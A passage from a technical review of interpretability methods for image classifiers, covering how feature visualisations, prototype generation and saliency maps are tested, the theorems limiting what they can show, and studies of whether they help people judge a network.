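ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement, and the differences were statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that the features of foundation models are less interpretable than those of supervised models of the same size.

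### How well does the conclusion hold up?

The plausibility result is the most robust. Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models that compare images with text, and both supervised transformers scored higher than all four foundation models with each one. But plausibility depends only on whether a description fits the top exemplars, so, like other checks based only on them, it can give a good score to a description that is too broad.

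The clicking result depends more on which saliency method supplies the answer key. With HSIC instead of RISE, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The two rankings correlate at 0.71, which is not significant with six models (p = 0.11). Colin and colleagues describe the broad order as preserved. That holds for ViT-B at the top and for DINOv2 and SigLIP at the bottom, but not for the claim that supervised models generally do better. Both saliency methods also work by disturbing parts of the image, so they could share errors that this comparison wouldn't reveal.

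The clicking score doesn't fully solve the problem of chance either. Random clicks would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is the fraction of pixels that are below average. This equals 0.5 only when m is 0.5. If a feature fires in one small area, m may be as high as 0.8, and random clicks would then average 0.35. This puts models with concentrated features at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why such models scored well.

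However, a participant who learned nothing from the references would probably click on the main object rather than at random. Many of the features probably activate there, because the researchers chose features that mattered to the classification. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, a rule based only on the main object was right 63% of the time. Colin and colleagues report no control with uninformative references for their new tasks, so we don't know how often clicking on the main object would succeed, or how much that varies between models.

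The sample of models is also small. Thousands of responses make the scores for these six models fairly precise, but the general claim compares four foundation models with only one supervised model of their size. The test may have favoured ViT-B, because the photographs and the method of choosing features came from ImageNet classification, which closely resembles a supervised model's training. The sparse autoencoders add some uncertainty too. When the researchers trained a second one for each model, only about half of the CLIP and DINOv3 features reappeared, compared with 84% for DINOv2. But restricting the analysis to features that reappeared changed each model's clicking score by at most 3.3 points.

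The paper's other main claim, that interpretability is unrelated to capability, is based on correlations across six models, which have to exceed about 0.8 in size to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, and one of those with performance at outlining objects was −0.77. None was significant, but the correlations with ImageNet accuracy are close to the −0.54 obtained with the 2024 measure across hundreds of models. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a substantial negative one.

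Colin and colleagues did find a strong relationship with locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Locality correlated at 0.91 with clicking scores and 0.99 with plausibility. They also point to DINOv3, whose training encourages local features and which scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on clicking. Concentrated features would give people something definite to point at and name. However, the 2023 study of individual units in convolutional networks found almost no relationship between how localised a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. Locality may matter more in transformers, or some other difference between these six models may explain the correlations.

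Participants always saw the three kinds of picture together, so the study can't rank the models by how easy they are to understand from synthetic images alone.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did, and not only for DINOv2. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). In the 2023 forced-choice study, people were more often right when they were more confident for almost all models if they saw exemplars, but for at most two models if they saw synthetic images.

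## Do the pictures reflect how a network handles ordinary images?

Synthetic images often help people less than exemplars do. One possible reason is that a network processes the two kinds of image differently. A synthetic cat and a photograph of a cat may both produce a high "cat" score but activate different units in earlier layers. The synthetic image would then be poor evidence of how the network recognises cats in photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens and proved a limit on what anyone can infer about a unit from the images that activate it most and least.

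### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test uses class units in the last layer of Inception V1, because the labels indicate which photographs should activate them. Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with the 2017 method. They ran these images and ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sub-layers. For each layer, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the activations for one image and those for another. The correlation is 1 if the activations have the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

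A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs activate some of the same units. The researchers therefore rescaled it:

similarity = (v − d)/(s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between a class's visualisations and photographs of that class, s is the average between two photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that, in that layer, a cat visualisation resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 means it resembles a cat photograph no more than a pizza photograph does.

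The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but they would expect agreement in the middle layers, where *Feature Visualization* had described units that respond to parts of objects. The rise in the last third is only partly reassuring, because the method generates each image to produce a high score for its class, which guarantees some agreement in the last layers.

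A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed simply because they look unlike the photographs the network learned from. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated s and d with two other sets of photographs, including NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class still resembled one another much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. The researchers conclude that an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the failure. But they compared the unfamiliar photographs with one another, which doesn't show how closely an unfamiliar image of a cat would match familiar ones. They also acknowledge that visualisations may be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

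More recent image models can also reach the same result in two ways. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images made by adding a few scattered marks to a white canvas. The models represent an image's content as a list of numbers, and the numbers for these images were very similar to those for a chosen target. When such an image was blended with a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before recovering as the photograph became dominant. It should have stayed high if the image were a faint version of the photograph.

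### What a low score means

A low score is good evidence that a visualisation doesn't show how the network gets from the pixels of a cat photograph to the answer "cat", but much weaker evidence that it misrepresents what the cat unit responds to. In the earlier two-pixel example, the correct picture of the unit was (1, 0), a mower without a lawn. Most photographs of mowers also contain grass, which activates grass units in earlier layers. An image of a mower alone would leave those units inactive and might score lower than (1, 0.9), which includes grass that has no effect on the mower unit. The test can therefore penalise a visualisation for leaving out irrelevant things, which is supposed to be the advantage of synthetic images.

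Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a misleading visualisation passes the test. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic visualisation of a cow in a field would still pass. They therefore call passing a necessary condition for trusting a visualisation, but not a sufficient one. Requiring a pass seems right if the aim is to explain how a network processes photographs, but the lone mower example suggests that it is too strict if the aim is to learn what a unit computes.

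Exemplars pass this test automatically because they are photographs, yet they can still mislead people about branches and birds. A strong prior also makes the test easier to pass. *Sparks of Explainability* uses a similar measure, the distance in intermediate layers between a visualisation and real images of its class. On this measure, MACO did better than the 2017 method on all three networks tested. According to the same work, though, any method with a learned prior will inevitably do well on such measures, because the prior forces its images to resemble photographs.

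*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises the related concern that, in tests of saliency maps, an altered image can produce the expected output through unusual internal activations.

### Images designed to follow natural paths

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) designed a method to pass an early version of the test. Like the 2017 method, it starts from noise and raises a class score, but it adjusts pixels directly instead of Fourier waves, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies much larger random transformations. These rescale the image by up to 30%, rotate it by up to 180 degrees and shift it by up to half its width. They tried 125 combinations and kept the one that gave the highest correlation with goldfish photographs in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

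They tested the method on 11 randomly chosen classes, none of them goldfish. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and correlated this average with the activations for the synthetic image, which they call a prototype. They did the same for individual photographs. The table gives the mean over all layers.

| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception V1 |
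|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the rescaled measure, these averages correspond to about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for Inception V1. By contrast, three images that Tagade and Rumbelow made with the 2017 method had correlations of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.33 in ResNet-18, lower than the average for photographs of the wrong class. On a measure that takes the size of the activations into account, the prototypes were closer to the class average than individual photographs typically were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of Inception V1's 223.

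A synthetic image can score above 1 without being a better explanation than a photograph. Suppose the activations for each cat photograph consist of a pattern common to all cats and an equally large pattern specific to that photograph. Two cat photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. An image that produces only the common pattern has a correlation of 0.71 with each photograph and almost 1 with the average of 100 photographs. A single photograph has a correlation of about 0.71 with that average. A high score therefore shows that an image is typical of its class, which can include the usual background, such as grass under a mower.

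The table also shows that the two baselines are close together. For ResNet-18, a change of 0.09 in the raw correlation moves the score from 0 to 1. In Tagade and Rumbelow's layer-by-layer results, the baselines are especially close in most of the network and separate clearly only near the end. A score near 0 in an early layer can therefore reflect a small difference in raw correlation. Geirhos and colleagues excluded a few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, but dividing by a slightly larger gap still magnifies noise.

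Tagade and Rumbelow tuned their method on the same kind of measure they report. It also worked on other classes and a second network, so the improvement probably isn't just an artifact of tuning. But they tested only class units, so the results don't show that it would work for hidden units.

They also used prototypes to predict how ResNet-18 would handle new photographs, which is more direct evidence. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more reliably on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs for each group. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples this small.

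Their other prediction came from the prototype for "mortarboard", which showed much less of a face than the gown prototype. They expected the network to confuse mortarboards with gowns when a face was visible, even if nobody was wearing a gown. Accuracy fell from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. This is stronger support, because they used the prototypes to predict which mistake the network would make. However, photographs of mortarboards on people differ from those of mortarboards alone in more than the face.

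*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever activates a unit. The method maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a is the unit's activation and h stands for the activations in an early layer. The penalty discourages changes that would make the network process the image very differently from the original. At a moderate λ, the resulting images correlated with photographs of the class more strongly, on average, than those photographs correlated with one another. The method builds in some of this agreement by starting from a photograph and penalising departures from it.

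These images can still mislead people. "School bus" was among the classes that a photograph of an iguana activated least. When the researchers altered the photograph to raise its "school bus" score, the image changed considerably, and a viewer might conclude that the network had detected bus-like features in the original. The researchers therefore recommend using a saliency map to hide changes in areas that didn't affect the unit's response to the original.

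They also tested people on photographs that activated a unit strongly but differed from its top exemplars. Participants chose which of two similar photographs would also activate the unit. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with exemplars and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about five points per condition, and the advantage over exemplars was small at best.

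VITAL and EnergyDPS also aim for images that resemble natural ones to the network. That resemblance may not be enough to make a method useful. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), prototype generation may be hard to use at scale for finding planted faults, because a class's many natural features can keep the fault from appearing in the generated image.

### What the maximum and minimum leave open

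Even an image that follows natural paths shows only one point at which a unit's activation is high. Geirhos and colleagues ask how well a user could predict the unit's activation on other images from such an image. They treat the unit as a function f of the pixel values, with every pixel and activation between 0 and 1. The user gets a perfect visualisation, which consists of the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. The user may then apply any rule to this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

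One simple rule is to predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image. Because f(x) lies between f_min and f_max, this prediction is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem is that, for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any visualisation, some function of the same kind has that visualisation and differs from the rule's prediction by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 on some image.

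A one-pixel image is enough for the proof. Two units can both have an activation of 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white, but differ in between. As the pixel gets brighter, one unit stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs to 1 by the time the brightness reaches 0.5 and stays there. At a brightness of 0.5, their activations are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Giving the flat stretches a slight slope makes each maximum and minimum unique and barely changes the error.) A small neural network can compute either function, so knowing that a unit belongs to a network doesn't help predict its activation.

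With two pixels, the same problem affects functions that don't bend at all. Consider

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both functions have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. If x₁ stands for a mower and x₂ for a lawn, f responds mainly to the mower and g mainly to the lawn, yet both visualisations show a mower on a lawn. Someone working from the visualisations alone has to make the same prediction for both functions. For a mower without a lawn, the best such prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for each. The visualisations are identical because the search raises every pixel that helps to the maximum brightness of 1, however little it helps.

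Geirhos and colleagues worked out what a user could predict if they knew more about the function.

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict activations, even approximately? | Can they tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it | No | No |
| A neural network learned it from data | No | No |
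| It changes no faster than a known rate, L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never reverses direction as pixels get brighter | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of several pixels | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

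"No" means that the information doesn't guarantee a good prediction, although it may sometimes allow one. The rate limit L helps only if it is tight. In the one-pixel example, L must be at least 1 because the activation rises by 1 over a distance of 1, but if L is 2 or more, both misleading functions are still possible. Convexity helps a little, because a convex function can't rise above the straight line between its minimum and maximum. For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove an unavoidable error of a quarter of the range instead of half.

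### How much does the theorem rule out?

The theorem is about what visualisations can guarantee, so it is compatible with the finding that synthetic images help people do better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that people can be right about particular units, but must then be wrong about other functions with the same visualisations. They see no current way to tell in advance which kind a given unit is. However, the theorem only requires that the misleading functions be possible, and a trained network might contain few of them.

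The table's row for learned functions covers any network that fits some set of data as well as possible, and the proof chooses the data so that the network learns the misleading functions. It doesn't show that training on ImageNet photographs leads to such functions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple, so training could plausibly produce them, but they leave open how often it does. The theorem also concerns the error on the worst possible image, which may not resemble any photograph. Someone studying a classifier would usually care more about the typical error on photographs.

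Real visualisation methods also differ from the idealised one in the theorem because they use penalties. If a researcher subtracts ½(x₁² + x₂²) when visualising f and g, the maximum is at (0.9, 0.1) for f and (0.1, 0.9) for g, so a viewer can read the weights from the images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could make straight-line functions predictable. But a prior that makes images more realistic can undo this benefit. With the earlier correlation of 0.9 between mowers and lawns, the visualisations become (0.99, 0.91) and (0.91, 0.99), which a viewer could hardly tell apart.

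Researchers usually look at several synthetic images and exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorem extends to this case, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. That is true, but extra evidence can still help a great deal. For f and g, measuring the activation at (1, 0) distinguishes them. For a straight-line function of an image with 150,528 values, determining all the weights and the constant would take 150,529 suitable measurements. Researchers look at far fewer pictures than that, but they don't need to know every weight. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly a rough description improves as a researcher sees more images.

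Tagade and Rumbelow reply that ordinary testing has the same limitation, since two models can give identical answers on a test set and differ on a future input. They recommend using visualisations to complement test sets. The comparison is fair for a single unseen image, but unlike a unit's maximum, a random test set lets us estimate the average error on similar images.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that some trained units are easier to predict because they are closer to linear. They took 84 units of Inception V1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured people's accuracy with synthetic images. Starting from each unit's 20 top photographs, they ran feature visualisation for 512 steps and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. A linear function would show no change, because its gradient is the same everywhere. People did better on units whose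 gradient turned less during the first few steps (correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and another measure of straightness, based on the whole path, did not correlate with people's accuracy (0.02, p = 0.86). The researchers call the evidence preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear to see whether their units become easier to interpret.

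For existing networks, they recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods such as exemplars. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations.

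## How are saliency maps tested, and why do the tests disagree?

A saliency map marks the pixels of one photograph that mattered to one output. It should be easier to check than a feature visualisation, because a tester can change those pixels and run the network again. But "mattered" has several reasonable meanings. Each saliency method and each test uses one of them, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another even if both tests work as intended.

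### Four measures of importance

Let f(x) be a network's score for some class on image x. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which gives pixel i the value

∂f/∂xᵢ

Activation maximisation uses this same sensitivity to tiny changes to alter an image. For a saliency map, the researcher calculates it once, for a real photograph, and displays it.

Occlusion makes a larger change. It replaces a pixel, or more often a patch, with a neutral value such as grey, and records how far the score falls:

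f(x) − f(x with i replaced)

Integrated gradients compares the photograph with a baseline image b, usually a black one. It follows a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the pixel's total change:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The values for all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness.

Grad-CAM uses the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. Let Aₖ be the grid of activations for channel k, and wₖ the gradient of the score with respect to that grid, averaged over all positions. The map is

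max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

This grid is coarse, and the researcher enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM maps therefore show smooth blobs, while gradient maps look speckled.

A function with one input shows how far these definitions can differ. Let f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the output is 1.

| Method | Calculation | Importance of the input |
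|---|---|---|
| Gradient | f is level around 2 | 0 |
| Occlusion, replacing the input with 0 | f(2) − f(0) | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 × an average slope of 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 1 × an average slope of 0 | 0 |

All four answers are correct. A slightly different input wouldn't change the output, but removing the input would, if "removing" means setting it to 0. The choice of baseline also has odd effects in photographs. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a value of zero, even if the network recognises a dog by its black nose.

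With two inputs, it also matters whether they change separately or together. Suppose a network needs to see only one of a dog's ears, so that f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), and both ears are visible, at (1, 1). The gradient is 0 for each ear. Occluding either ear alone changes nothing, but occluding both lowers the score by 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each ear 0.5. SHAP, another popular method, also gives each ear 0.5, by averaging an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs being present or absent. The explanation therefore depends on whether the inputs are pixels, patches or larger regions, as Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) point out in *MorphoSHAP*. Their method applies SHAP to connected shapes in the image.

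It can also be unclear which question a saliency map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Suppose the husky score is d + e, where d is evidence for dogs in general, such as a muzzle, and e is evidence from blue eyes, and the shih-tzu score is just d. The gradient of the husky score marks both kinds of evidence, while the gradient of the difference between the two scores marks only the eyes. The first map correctly answers "Why husky?", but someone who sees the muzzle highlighted may mistake it for the reason the classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu".

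### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most direct way to test a saliency map is to change the pixels it ranks highest. In the deletion test, the tester replaces pixels in order of importance and plots the class probability. If the map is good, the probability should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred image, and restores the pixels in the same order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the prediction should rise quickly if the map is faithful. Both scores are still standard, and Prabhakaran and colleagues use them for MorphoSHAP.

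These tests are a form of occlusion, so they favour methods that define importance in the same way. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, which is correct for small changes, but a deletion test that sets the input to 0 would penalise it because the output falls from 1 to 0. The paper that introduced the two curves also introduced RISE, which makes its maps by hiding random parts of the image and so probably does well on them.

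A more serious problem is that the altered images are unlike any in the training set. A network may misclassify a photograph with thousands of grey or black holes wherever the holes are. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by removing pixels at random. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced by the average colour. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

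Elisha and colleagues found the same trends when they used blur and noise instead of their usual black pixels. This gives some reassurance that the trends don't depend on the choice of replacement, but blurred and noisy patches, like black ones, are absent from ordinary photographs.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to solve this problem. They calculated a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and tested it on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the replaced pixels contained information about the class.

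They applied this test to 18 versions of saliency methods on ImageNet, a bird dataset and a food dataset, and trained each network five times. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level, and no better than a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. (Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer during the backward calculation.) SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. But squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random removal.

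Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network ROAR tests at the end isn't the one the maps were meant to explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very probably used the missing pixels too, but their own demonstration on artificial data gives a reason for doubt. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which contained any information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until only the four informative features remained. Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence that ROAR is the better test.

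However, all 16 features also contained the same large source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four, and a least-squares fit will generally do so. The original model therefore depended on those 12 features, and deletion without retraining detected this dependence. The retrained model cancelled the noise in another way, so ROAR correctly identified which features contain information about the label but misidentified which ones the original model used.

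Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove a similar point in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using images of two pixels. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the left pixel. If a badly trained model relies on the right pixel instead, a faithful map marks that pixel and ROAR removes it. The new network can still predict the label perfectly from the left pixel, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score. A map that always marks the left pixel gets the best possible score, even though it ignores the model.

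A map's shape alone can also improve its ROAR score. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues compared removing scattered random pixels with removing one random rectangle of equal area. With half of each image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. Neither mask contains any information about the network. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it can't recover a bird's head that the rectangle has removed.

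This suggests that blurring a map can easily improve its score. Song and colleagues tested this on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce other distortions. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blurred version depends only on the original map.

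Blurring might still improve a map. Averaging ten readings from an unreliable thermometer adds no information to them, but it gives a better estimate of the temperature, and a blurred map might likewise be a better guide to the important region than a speckled one. ROAR can't distinguish this kind of improvement from a change in the map's shape. The problem probably affects published rankings. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so they smoothed their own and got a similar score.

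### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the check that replaces a network's weights with random numbers. They worked from the output layer back towards the input, randomising one more layer each time, and compared each new map with the original. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so it learned nothing general about what the classes look like. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map couldn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

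Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed as the network lost everything it had learned, and looked much like the output of an edge detector. The crispness that people had liked in guided backpropagation's maps came mostly from the photograph.

The result for integrated gradients depends on how the maps are compared. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, a person could still make out the bird in the map, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps remained high. When the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so the outline of the photograph survives even when the gradient is meaningless. Researchers often display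 only the absolute values, and would therefore see a plausible map of the bird even though the network could no longer recognise birds.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a map isn't always faulty if it looks the same for a trained network and a random one. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. ImageNet photographs with one large object in the centre might cause the same problem.

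They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from that of an untrained network. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. The map should highlight the espresso, which is in the first group, and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did this, while maps from a random network highlighted both objects. The evidence consists mostly of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The original failure still matters for ordinary photographs, where the method's maps may look the same whether or not the network works.

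Passing both checks doesn't prove much either, because a method that returned fresh random noise each time would also pass. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists later versions of the layer-randomisation check that randomise from the bottom up or average over noisy copies of the image. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic because of problems with top-down randomisation, the subject of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). *Hidden Monotonicity* also found that one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals even after the last three layers of a VGG network were randomised.

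### Agreement with human annotations

Many papers compare maps with boxes that people drew around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box. Other scores measure how much the highlighted area overlaps with the box, using the same ratio as *Network Dissection*.

These scores assume that the network uses the object to classify the image. The classifier that told huskies from wolves used the snow in the background, so a faithful map would highlight the snow and score a miss, while a misleading map that highlighted the animal would score a hit. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias. A map looks correct to us if it highlights what we would have used, even when the network used something else. The scores therefore measure plausibility, which is reasonable for locating objects but poor for finding out whether a network has learned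 the wrong cue.

Models that match images with text can fail in a way that these scores are unlikely to reveal. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that if someone asks for a map of "cat" in a photograph that contains only a dog, the map often highlights the dog. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, which works like a direction in space, and related words have similar directions. Many of the saliency methods are approximately linear in the word's direction. If θ is the angle between "dog" and "cat", the map for "cat" is then

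cos θ × (map for "dog") + remainder

Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, cos θ averaged 0.59 and was never zero. At that average, the "cat" map contains the "dog" map at more than half strength. The "dog" map would still fall inside the box around the dog and count as a hit. A tester would have to enter the name of an animal that isn't in the image to discover that the highlighting has little to do with the word.

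### An impossibility theorem

Completeness, the property that a map's values add up to the change in the model's output, does not guarantee accuracy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's importance depends only on its own function.

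The theorem concerns someone who uses a map to decide how the output would change if one input varied within a small range around its current value. For example, they may want to know whether increasing it would raise the output. A method's sensitivity is the probability that the user detects a behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability that they correctly rule it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. For any rule that relies only on the map,

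specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, as a black baseline usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and most saliency methods give the right answer for them.

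Three functions illustrate the proof. Each has f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1, so by completeness, integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives the same attribution at x = 2 for all three, namely 1.

| Function | Behaviour around x = 2 | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | Rises | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(x, 1) | Level | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5x up to x = 1, then 2 − 0.5x | Falls | 1 | −0.5 |

Reading a value of 1 as "increasing this input will raise the output" is correct for the first function and wrong for the other two. The gradient distinguishes all three, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can over a small enough range, but it fails over larger ranges, where the function may bend.

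Like the theorem about feature visualisations, this one concerns the worst case, so saliency maps might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They tested whether the maps could be used to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

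The image result is limited evidence against saliency maps, because each test changed a single pixel by up to a tenth of its range, and hardly anyone uses a heatmap to learn about a single pixel. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiment doesn't show how well a highlighted region predicts the effect of changing the whole region. The theorem also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which doesn't satisfy completeness.

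Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question to answer, then running the model repeatedly to measure the answer. They calculate that, for a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect from a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is practical for checking one suspected watermark, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know where to look, which is when a saliency map would be most useful.

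The plain gradient passed the randomisation checks, did worse than random removal under ROAR, and did better than integrated gradients in theory. These results are compatible because the tests measure different properties. The gradient depends on the network's weights and correctly predicts the effect of tiny changes, but it doesn't pick out the pixels that contain most of the information about the class. An overall ranking would hide these differences, so a researcher choosing a method needs to know which properties the job requires.

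### Do heatmaps help people judge a classifier?

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people decide when to believe a classifier. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heatmap, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a separate model that highlights whatever stands out in a photograph, regardless of the classifier. A fifth saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the photograph being judged.

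The researchers recruited 320 lay participants who passed their checks. About half were tested on ImageNet classes and half on 120 dog breeds, and each answered 30 questions. The network had classified a third of the images correctly. Another third were ordinary photographs it had misclassified, and the rest were photographs altered to fool it.

| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
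|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

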